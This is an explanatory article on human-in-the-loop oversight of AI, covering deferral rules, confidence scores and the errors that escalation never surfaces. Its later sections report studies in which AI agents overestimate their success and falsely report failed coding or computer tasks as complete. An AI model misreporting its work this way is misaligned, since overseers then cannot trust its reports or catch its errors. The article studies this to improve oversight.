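# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: the limits of escalation and the case for human validators

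## What does "human in the loop" mean?

"Human in the loop" means that a person helps operate an automated system, which may use artificial intelligence (AI). The person may fly an aircraft alongside its autopilot, authorise a weapon to fire, label photographs from which a program learns, or sign off every loan that software recommends. In another common arrangement, escalation-only oversight, the software works alone and passes a case to a person only when it detects that it has reached its limits. The weakness of this arrangement is that software can make mistakes without detecting them.

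The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings because several fields used it before AI companies and regulators did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human gives responses that become training data. Someone who uses an AI agent today (a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal) may have all three roles at once.

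### Pilots, weapons and labels

The loop was originally a feedback loop in control engineering. A sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller compares it with the desired state, and the difference drives a motor or rudder that narrows the gap. Then the sensor measures again. In *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume for NASA subtitled "Man in the Loop", Smith (1967) recalls that the pilot closed this loop in early aircraft, which were unstable without one. Engineers modelled pilots much as they modelled any other component, with a gain, a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and a further lag for nerves and muscles.

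By the 1960s autopilots had taken over the job of stabilising aircraft, and the pilot had become what Smith calls a "systems manager". Smith already saw that a pilot with the authority to interrupt an automatic function can take it over competently only by monitoring it continuously, in which case the designers may as well make the pilot an essential part of it. A pilot who takes over may need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to the controls, which can be far too long in an emergency.

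Engineers came to call the manager's job supervisory control. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's standard definition, in which human operators intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the inner control loop by itself. Writers on aviation now often distinguish between being "in the loop" and "on the loop". For Immanuel Barshi, a person in the loop controls the machine directly, and a person on the loop supervises the automation and must be ready to step in if it fails. Rahwan also describes a later development that leads directly to escalation. Designers of computer interfaces began to build "mixed-initiative" systems, in which the software decides when and how to engage the human.

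In the debate on weapons, too, the meaning depends on the preposition. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three classes. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch treated an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop where supervision is very limited, a qualification that applies well beyond weapons.

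Even with clear definitions, people disagreed about which class the rules required. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) took the directive to require a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on US defences against drones, also said in 2021 that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, called Pelini "simply wrong". Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its 2023 update, agrees in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The drafters deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the directive. The department instead asks for "appropriate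 levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Horowitz's example of the difference is Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the gun engages them faster than any human could. The operator is then in the loop for the decision to go automatic, but not for each burst of fire. Horowitz would rather give up loop language for autonomous weapons, though he accepts it for nuclear weapons, where US policy does promise a human "in the loop". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

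The phrase also has a non-military use in machine learning. Rahwan counts among the humans in the loop the workers who label images for training and anyone who marks an email as spam. In a method called active learning, the program selects the examples it is least certain about and a person labels only those, which saves a good deal of labour. This is close to escalation, since the program's uncertainty determines what the person sees. It differs in that the person's label is used to improve the model rather than to settle the case.

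Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor is no longer useful. They accept that training can contain a real loop, because human feedback returns to the model. But a deployed decision system usually has no loop, because it takes in information from many sources and produces a decision, and nothing routinely flows back to those sources. They also point out that a colleague who is "in the loop" about a project is only kept informed, whereas a pilot in a control loop changes what the aircraft does. A supplier can therefore promise a human in the loop and provide someone who is only kept informed, while letting customers assume that this person can change what the system does. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing, and argue that the law can encourage it. Some rights under the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) apply only to decisions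 based solely on automated processing, so involving a person, even nominally, may mean that those rights do not apply. They advise asking what effect the person has, and for evidence of it.

### A system that asks for help

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, sort systems by who is in control. They say the AI is in control of a human-in-the-loop system, and describe such systems as "generally autonomous AI agents that might seek specific help from humans". In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decisions and the AI assists. In one of their examples, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The AI suggests that the physician reconsider because of the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or explains that the pain has to come first. The physician could still treat patients without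 the AI. A video recommender that accepts corrections from people is human-in-the-loop, because the AI chooses what to show and human comments are one more input.

Natarajan and colleagues observe that developers usually evaluate human-in-the-loop systems by the accuracy of the AI, and they argue that AI-in-the-loop systems need a broader evaluation that includes the effect on the person and on the final outcome. The usual measure is awkward for oversight because the AI's accuracy doesn't measure how well people decide the cases they receive.

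*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) gives the plainest wording of the escalation meaning: the AI does the work by itself but "escalates to a human for exceptions or low-confidence cases". Many writers use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Under that scheme, a system that calls people for exceptions would be closer to "on" than "in" the loop. Natarajan and colleagues' category includes escalation, but also covers people who correct or supervise the AI without waiting for a request. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop whether its staff read every decision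 or only a tenth of them.

Consider an insurer whose AI decides claims for damage to homes. For each claim the system reads the policy, the form and the photographs, and reaches a provisional decision to pay or refuse. It also produces a confidence score, a number for how likely that decision is to be right. When the score is high, the decision takes effect and a letter goes to the customer. When the score is low, the system defers, which means that it passes the claim to a human adjuster instead of deciding it. (A cut-off on the score is only the simplest rule for deferral.)

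Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a week and the system passes 150 of them to the adjuster. Suppose also that 60 of its provisional decisions are wrong, 40 among the 150 and 20 among the other 850. The 40 are flagged errors, which are wrong outputs that the system marked for human attention. The 20 are unflagged errors. An adjuster who never makes a mistake will correct all 40, but the 20 will still go out to customers, and a second or better-trained adjuster would not change that.

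One of the 20 might be a claim for a pipe that burst overnight. The system misclassifies the stain in the photograph as slow seepage, which the policy excludes, and refuses the claim with a score of 0.98. If the customer complains, somebody will review the decision. But if the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, the customer has little reason to mention it.

Whether an error counts as flagged depends on whether the system flagged that particular output. This is easy to confuse in fraud detection, which Natarajan and colleagues list among the tasks suited to automation. The AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. A fraudulent payment that the AI passes as normal is an unflagged error, even though the system's job is to flag fraud.

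Unflagged errors can also survive when a person must approve everything the AI proposes. Malmqvist and Barber built their own system, now on trial at four UK planning authorities, to avoid the escalation model. The software lists the names, addresses, signatures and other personal details it finds in a planning document, and an officer confirms each item before the software blacks it out. In tests before the trial, the software found 97% of names and 92% of signatures. Because the other 8% of signatures weren't listed, even an officer who carefully checks every listed item will miss them unless they also read the document.

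### Gates and switches

Because the term has so many rival usages, a test that does not depend on the label is useful. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose one based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop, which they call being a gate, if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or a switch, if the process produces outputs by default but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override them.

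In practice, the question is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux illustrate this with two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is just one more increment of machine authority, but if the operator is away, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

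The test establishes only where a person stands in the process. A mandatory signature is a gate even if it has become routine. Baum and Laux state explicitly that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight. They reserve "human overseer" for a person whose preparation and position allow them to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. On their account, a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it, contrary to the common assumption that "in" is always safer than "on".

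Escalation-only oversight fits neither definition if one treats the insurer's claims handling as a single process. Most decisions go out without the adjuster, so the adjuster is not in the loop. But the deferred claims wait until the adjuster acts, and Baum and Laux count a person as on the loop only where every default run of the process yields an output by itself. The answer is to divide the process, as they do with a self-driving car. If the car needs confirmation to change lanes, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it picks its route by default and the driver can overrule it, the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be either. The same treatment of the insurer gives this:

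| Arrangement | If the adjuster does nothing | The adjuster's role |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster must approve every claim | The claim waits | Gate |
| Adjuster sees every decision and has a day to veto it | The decision takes effect | Switch |
| Escalation-only, claim passed to the adjuster | The claim waits | Gate |
| Escalation-only, claim not passed on | The decision takes effect | None |

Under escalation-only oversight, 150 claims need the adjuster's approval and the other 850 go through without it. The AI decides which claims go to the adjuster. The burst-pipe claim should have been one of them, but the AI misread the photograph and gave the misreading a high score, so the adjuster never saw it.

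Other people at the insurer may still have some influence over the 850. Baum and Laux recognise an asynchronous form of being on the loop, in which someone periodically reviews the system's work and corrects its future behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a real case in which tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux also describe an anticipatory form, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and can revise them later. A manager who chooses the score below which claims go to an adjuster, and changes it after seeing the results, arguably does this. Neither the periodic reviewer nor the manager can stop a particular wrong letter from going out.

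Two other roles can catch errors that the system misses. A validator checks outputs against the evidence before they take effect, whether or not the system has flagged them. In the burst-pipe claim, the validator would be a gate. A supervisor watches the whole process and can correct or stop it. In the same claim, the supervisor would be a switch, but only if something prompted them to act before the letter was sent.

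## How does an AI system decide when to call a person?

The best cut-off for a system's confidence score depends on how harmful mistakes are and how much a person's time costs. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on pattern recognition, published the optimal rule for setting it in 1970, and systems still use versions of that rule.

### Chow's rule

Take the insurer again. Suppose that a wrong decision on a claim costs 100 (in any unit), a correct one costs nothing, and an adjuster's time to decide the claim costs 5. Suppose also, for now, that the adjuster is never wrong. If the AI's chance of error on a claim is *e*, letting its decision stand costs 100 × *e* on average, while deferring costs 5. Deferring is therefore cheaper whenever *e* is above 5%. With *E* for the cost of an error and *R* for the cost of a review, the system should defer when

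*e* × *E* > *R*, which is the same as *e* > *R* / *E*.

Researchers usually set the cost of an error to 1 and write *c* for the cost of a review. In that notation, the system should decide alone only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*).

Real adjusters make mistakes too. If the adjuster gets a share *h* of claims wrong, deferring costs *R* for the time plus *h* × *E* for the mistakes, and the condition becomes

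*e* > *R* / *E* + *h*.

For an adjuster who errs on 4% of claims, the cut-off rises from 5% to 9%, so the AI's decision should stand at any score of 0.91 or more, provided the score is an accurate probability. The burst-pipe claim had a score of 0.98, which implies an expected cost of 2 for letting the refusal stand and 9 for deferring it. This arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a score that was wrong.

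For a yes-or-no decision, the rule makes the system defer when the probability of "yes" falls within a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where *c* is 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, "no" if it is below 0.2, and defers in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96, so the score only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off. The band narrows as *c*, the cost of a review, rises, and it disappears at 0.5 because the more likely of two answers is never wrong more than half the time.

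A single cut-off is often too crude. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) generalizes the rule by letting the cost of deferring vary from case to case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class. The insurer could set a stricter cut-off for refusals than for payments.

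A confidence score may also fail to reflect that a case is unfamiliar to the model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A model can be badly wrong about novel cases because it has to extrapolate. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person before the model sees them. Such a filter might catch the insurer's first claim for a battery fire. But because the filter doesn't use the model's output, it can't identify familiar-looking claims that the model gets wrong.

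### Choosing an error rate instead of a cost

Chow's rule requires numerical weights for errors and for calls to a person, and often nobody can set them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding how much weight to put on disengaging a car's autopilot. Their alternative, selective prediction, starts from the error rate that the user will accept. It uses coverage, the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. In the insurer's week, coverage is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, and selective risk is 20 out of 850, or about 2.4%.

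Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained image classifier and a sample of labelled images it was not trained on. They sort the sample by the classifier's confidence, try a cut-off in the middle, and use the number of errors above it to calculate a ceiling on the true error rate. If the ceiling is below the target error rate, they lower the cut-off to accept more images; otherwise, they raise it. After about a dozen rounds, they have a cut-off that meets the target with a probability of 99.9%.

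They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was about 93.5% accurate.

| Highest error rate the user will accept | Share decided automatically | Error rate on that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| No deferral | 100% | about 6.5% |

Out of 10,000 photographs, about 400 go to a person under the 5% target, and the network mislabeled nearly half of those. Under the 1% target, about 1,740 more go to a person, and fewer than a quarter of these are mislabeled. Each further reduction in errors takes more human work than the one before, and about 70 wrong labels still go through at the 1% target.

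The guarantee covers the average over all accepted cases, not any particular one, and it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. If the insurer starts selling policies in a region with different houses, it needs a new sample.

Users can instead fix the coverage and look for the lowest error rate, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out. This is probably closer to how an office with one adjuster works. If the adjuster has time for 150 claims, the office sets the cut-off so that the system refers 150 claims.

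*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) later applied selective prediction to language models that judge other models' answers. On one set of comparisons, the system guaranteed over 80% agreement with human judges while covering almost 80% of the cases. It escalates from a cheap model to a stronger one, so "escalate" in a product description doesn't necessarily mean that a person is involved.

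### When the person is the weaker judge

Both methods so far treat the person as equally good at everything. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named methods that drop this assumption "learning to defer". Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Ordinary rejection would send these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide even though it is unreliable on them. The paper proves that ordinary rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

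Suppose the insurer's AI errs on 30% of claims about cracked walls and the adjuster on 40%. Deferring such a claim costs an average of 5 + 40 = 45, against 30 for leaving it with the AI, so the AI's decision should stand even though it is very uncertain. For claims that depend on the wording of the policy, suppose the AI errs on 8% and the adjuster on 1%. Deferring then costs 6, against 8 for leaving the claim with the AI, so these claims should go to the adjuster even though the AI's error rate is below the general cut-off of 9%.

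Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train a system to classify cases and decide when to call a person at the same time. They add one more output, "defer", to the classifier's list of possible answers. Each training example includes the true answer and a human expert's answer. Training always strengthens the output for the true answer, and strengthens "defer" only when the expert was right. The trained system sends a case to the expert if "defer" scores highest. With ideal training, it defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

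One could instead train the classifier alone, then estimate its reliability and the expert's and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag use a toy example to show why this can fail. The data contain a large group that the expert classifies perfectly and a small group that a simple model could learn. A simple model trained to fit both groups fits neither. If the classifier and the rule for deferring to the expert are trained together, the classifier can specialise in the small group and leave the large one to the expert.

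Companies often can't retrain the model. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes the usual workaround, a two-stage method that leaves the existing model unchanged and learns only when to defer to an expert. This still requires many examples of the experts' decisions, which *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) treats as a significant practical barrier. It proposes building a profile of each new expert from a few of their decisions.

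People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and adjusts its deferrals to match. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than standard learning to defer. To use it, an organisation has to check some of the expert's decisions afterwards so that the system has a record to learn from. A drawback is that the AI keeps more of its own doubtful decisions when the person is tired. If an adjuster's error rate rises from 4% to 15%, for example, the insurer's cut-off rises from 9% to 20%.

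### Where a language model's score comes from

An image classifier normally produces a number for each category, but a language model produces text, so developers have to construct a confidence score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, describe three ways to construct one, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods into the same three families.

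**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the answer is a single label such as "refuse", the probability of that label can serve as the confidence score. For longer answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, average over the tokens so that longer answers aren't penalised. The score measures how likely the model is to produce the answer given the preceding text, which isn't quite the chance that the answer is true. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Rewriting the prompt is therefore likely to require a new cut-off for calling a person.

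A developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This measures which number the model produces on request, and models produce some numbers more often than others. On one set of texts, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values and wrote 95% more than half the time. With so few values, the user has few choices of cut-off for deferring texts to a person. Deferring 23.6% of the texts gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required deferring 39.7%. When the researchers also used the probabilities behind each digit the model wrote, deferring 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

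**Agreement among repeated samples.** The system answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. The score measures how stable the answer is. Four runs cost roughly four times as much as one, but the method works even when a supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities.

All three scores come from the model whose answer is in doubt. If the insurer's AI consistently mistakes the burst pipe for seepage, it may refuse the claim in 49 runs out of 50, which gives a score of 0.98.

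Chow's rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of the claims that score 0.9 should be right. Language models' scores are often too high, in which case a cut-off of 0.91 lets through more errors than the insurer planned for. Developers can often correct this afterwards by rescaling the scores on a labelled sample, but rescaling doesn't change how the scores rank the claims. Selective prediction only needs that ranking to put likely errors below likely successes, because its labelled sample supplies the error rates.

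A developer can also leave the comparison to the model, and there is evidence that models do something like it unprompted. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low. In one model, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence, and the model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it. They also found that token probabilities and stated confidence each capture only part of the information about confidence inside the model.

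*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the confidence cut-off, *t*, in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points at a cut-off of 0.9. A model with probability *q* of being right expects *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points for answering, which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than *t* confident, which is Chow's rule in the form of an exam-marking scheme.

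Early attempts failed to train a single model that could follow any confidence target the user set. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure largely to a standard training step that rescales the rewards, which erases most of the difference between small and large penalties. With that step removed and the effect of the largest penalties limited, a small model learned to respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% the user asked for.

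### Rules that ignore the score

Escalation can follow a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the system scores its own work. The insurer could send every refusal of a claim above 5,000 to an adjuster. If the burst-pipe claim is for 8,000, an adjuster will see it even though the AI has not detected a problem.

Software for AI agents now lets people set in advance when an action needs approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of documentation for developers, describes a tool that cancels customers' orders. If the developer marks the tool as needing approval, the model can still choose to use it, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a system in which customers can set rules for buying concert tickets and let an agent buy them later with nobody present.

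Companies often recommend two kinds of escalation together, which makes them easy to confuse. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises that agents escalate when they encounter errors or high-risk decisions, such as large refunds. An agent can escalate an error only if something detects it, but a refund limit works whether or not the refund is a mistake.

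Fixed rules can also select the wrong cases. A limit of 5,000 sends the adjuster many large claims that are simple and none of the small ones that are difficult. If the rule uses the sum that the customer claims, the AI's reading of the photograph can't affect whether the claim exceeds the limit. If it uses the AI's estimate of the damage, a low estimate can keep the claim under the limit. A rule can also send people too many cases. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and recommends requiring approval only for high-risk operations.

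### The case for escalation

The attraction of confidence-based escalation is that it spends scarce human time where the machine is weakest. In the insurer's week, the 150 deferred claims contained 40 of the AI's 60 errors. An adjuster who picked 150 claims at random would find about 9. With the costs used above, and an adjuster who gets 4% of claims wrong, the week looks like this:

| Who decides | Claims the adjuster handles | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
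|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0 | 60 | 6,000 |
| The adjuster alone | 1,000 | 40 | 9,000 |
| The AI, with escalation | 150 | 26 | 3,350 |

With escalation, the AI and the adjuster together make fewer mistakes than either would alone, and the process takes 15% of the adjuster's time. Of the 26 mistakes that remain, 20 are the errors the AI did not flag.

The result depends on the adjuster being accurate on the deferred claims in particular, which may well be hard for people too. The AI was wrong on about 27% of them. Once the adjuster's error rate on the same claims passes about 22%, the adjuster's mistakes and time together cost the insurer more than leaving every claim to the AI would have.

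Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a real task that meets the conditions. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI that checks the facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence score was the share of ratings that agreed with the majority. When the score was 0.62 or lower, the researchers used people's ratings instead, and this combination was more accurate than the AI or the people alone. The scores were fairly well calibrated, and people did better than the AI on sentences with low scores, although they did worse over the whole set.

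## Which errors never reach the person?

Under escalation-only oversight, a person can correct only the errors that the system flags. If a system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong and flags a share *s* of those errors, then at least

*e* × (1 − *s*)

of all its outputs stay wrong, however good the person is. The insurer's AI gets 6% of claims wrong and flags two-thirds of those errors, so the floor is 2%, or 20 claims in a week of 1,000.

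Real reviewers fail to fix some flagged errors, and some organisations also check outputs that the system didn't flag. Suppose people fix a flagged error with probability *h*. Suppose they also review a share *q* of the unflagged outputs, picked at random, and catch an error in a reviewed output with probability *v*. The share of outputs that stay wrong is then

*e* × [*s* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q* × *v*)].

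The first part of the bracket covers flagged errors that people fail to fix. The second covers unflagged errors that nobody reviews, or that a reviewer reads and misses. With escalation alone, *q* is zero, so a better reviewer can reduce only the first part.

An adjuster who gets 4% of claims wrong makes 6 mistakes on the insurer's 150 deferred claims. If all 6 are AI errors that the adjuster failed to correct, *h* is 34 out of 40, or 0.85, and the formula gives 26 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Replacing the adjuster with a perfect one would reduce that to 20. Having the same adjuster also check half of the other 850 claims, with a catch rate of 60%, would achieve the same reduction, but the adjuster would have to read 425 more claims to find 6 errors.

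The formula leaves out wrong overrides, where a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one. That is a serious omission when the reviewers are less accurate than the AI.

### The errors in DeepMind's experiment

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how many errors can escape human correction in practice. Their AI rated 1,918 sentences and got 87.7% of them right. The combined system used people's ratings for the 280 sentences with low scores. The AI was right on 60.5% of those and people on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the low-scoring sentences and about 125 were in the rest, where the system kept the AI's ratings.

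| AI's score | Sentences | AI's accuracy | AI's errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower, rated by people | 280 | 60.5% | about 111 |
| Above 0.62, AI's rating stands | 1,638 | about 92.4% (calculated) | about 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | about 236 |

More than half of the AI's errors were therefore in sentences where its rating was final. Even if people had rated all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. This happened even though the scores were fairly well calibrated.

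A higher cut-off would have sent more of the 125 errors to people, but it would also have cost more, since a cut-off of 0.75 covers 611 sentences, more than twice as many as the original. From about 0.74 upwards, the combination was no more accurate than the AI alone, because the people did worse than the AI on the sentences where it was confident. The researchers had recruited them for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. By the same kind of calculation, they were wrong about roughly 292 of the 1,638 sentences above the original cut-off, compared with the AI's 125, so using their ratings there would have introduced more errors than it corrected. However, they rated the sentences from scratch, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they would have checked the AI's answers and evidence.

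### Agents that grade their own work

DeepMind's scores at least fell where the AI was less accurate. AI agents' judgements of their own work are often much less informative. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then read the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct, and automated tests checked the code. In a variant, the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs before estimating.

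| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction, bug hunt | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| Separation, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Separation, bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Separation here, which researchers call AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect scores 1. Escalation depends on separation because a cut-off is useful only if wrong outputs tend to fall below it.

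Suppose a company accepted any code that scored at least 0.7 and sent the rest to a programmer. Under ordinary review, 72% of the failed solutions across the three models scored that high, so the programmer would not have seen them. The bug hunt reduced that share to 45%, at about twice the cost per task.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs affected the models differently. In one task, which involved adding an identifier to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%. The code did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered the scores of correct and incorrect solutions by almost the same amount, 0.11 and 0.12, so the model didn't get better at telling them apart. The gap between those scores widened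 for the other two models, but so few solutions were correct that the improvement could be due to chance.

Estimates made before any code was written separated success from failure slightly better than ordinary review did, by 0.02 to 0.09, but these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on code that looks plausible. On one task, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, although the solution was wrong.

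### Newer models

More recent agents still report failed work as finished. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long software projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, with a time limit of two to four hours per step, and hidden tests decide whether a step passes. The researchers classified a sample of 2,157 of the agents' final reports. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. In 26% it named a specific problem, in 3% it blamed the time limit, and in 19% it left no final report.

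| | All steps that failed | Steps reported complete that failed | Failed steps where the agent named a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | at most 37% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 26% |

The last column approximates *s*. By calculation, at most 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's steps failed without the agent naming a problem. The share is this low because the model made fewer errors and flagged more of them. Across all nine models, about 34% of steps were wrong and reported as complete. Grok 4.7's steps failed nearly as often when it reported completion as when it didn't, so users could learn almost nothing from those reports about whether a step had succeeded.

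In 18 of the projects, the task was to make code faster, and a step with correct code still failed if the code was no faster than the reference solution. Some of the reports of completion were therefore less misleading than they appear from the totals.

A better model doesn't always flag more of its errors. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer through its screen, on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one, based on Qwen3.7-plus, solved 290. It never declared failure, so its user would have received no calls for help, even though 64 of its 331 claims of success were false. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 and declared failure 142 times, but it also made 118 false claims of success. Going by unflagged errors alone, the stronger agent is still the better choice, because it made far fewer errors in total.

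False reports are common outside tests too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work in 37% of them. Such a claim doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, since an agent can misdescribe work that succeeded. They also collected a separate set of 339 such claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. One agent said it had repaired a database's setup, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors because the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

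### Unfamiliar conditions

Researchers studied confident errors, which they called "unknown unknowns", well before language models became common. In 2015, Joshua Attenberg, Panagiotis Ipeirotis and Foster Provost described *Beat the Machine*, a system that paid people to find web pages a classifier would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was confident in its mistake. They wanted an alternative to checking random samples, which turn up few such errors when the classifier is usually right.

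Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search in 2017, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Their method sorts a model's confident predictions into groups of similar cases, asks a person to label a few from each, and concentrates on the groups where errors turn up. They give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, which labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Nothing in the training data showed that colour is a bad guide, so the confidence score doesn't flag the error.

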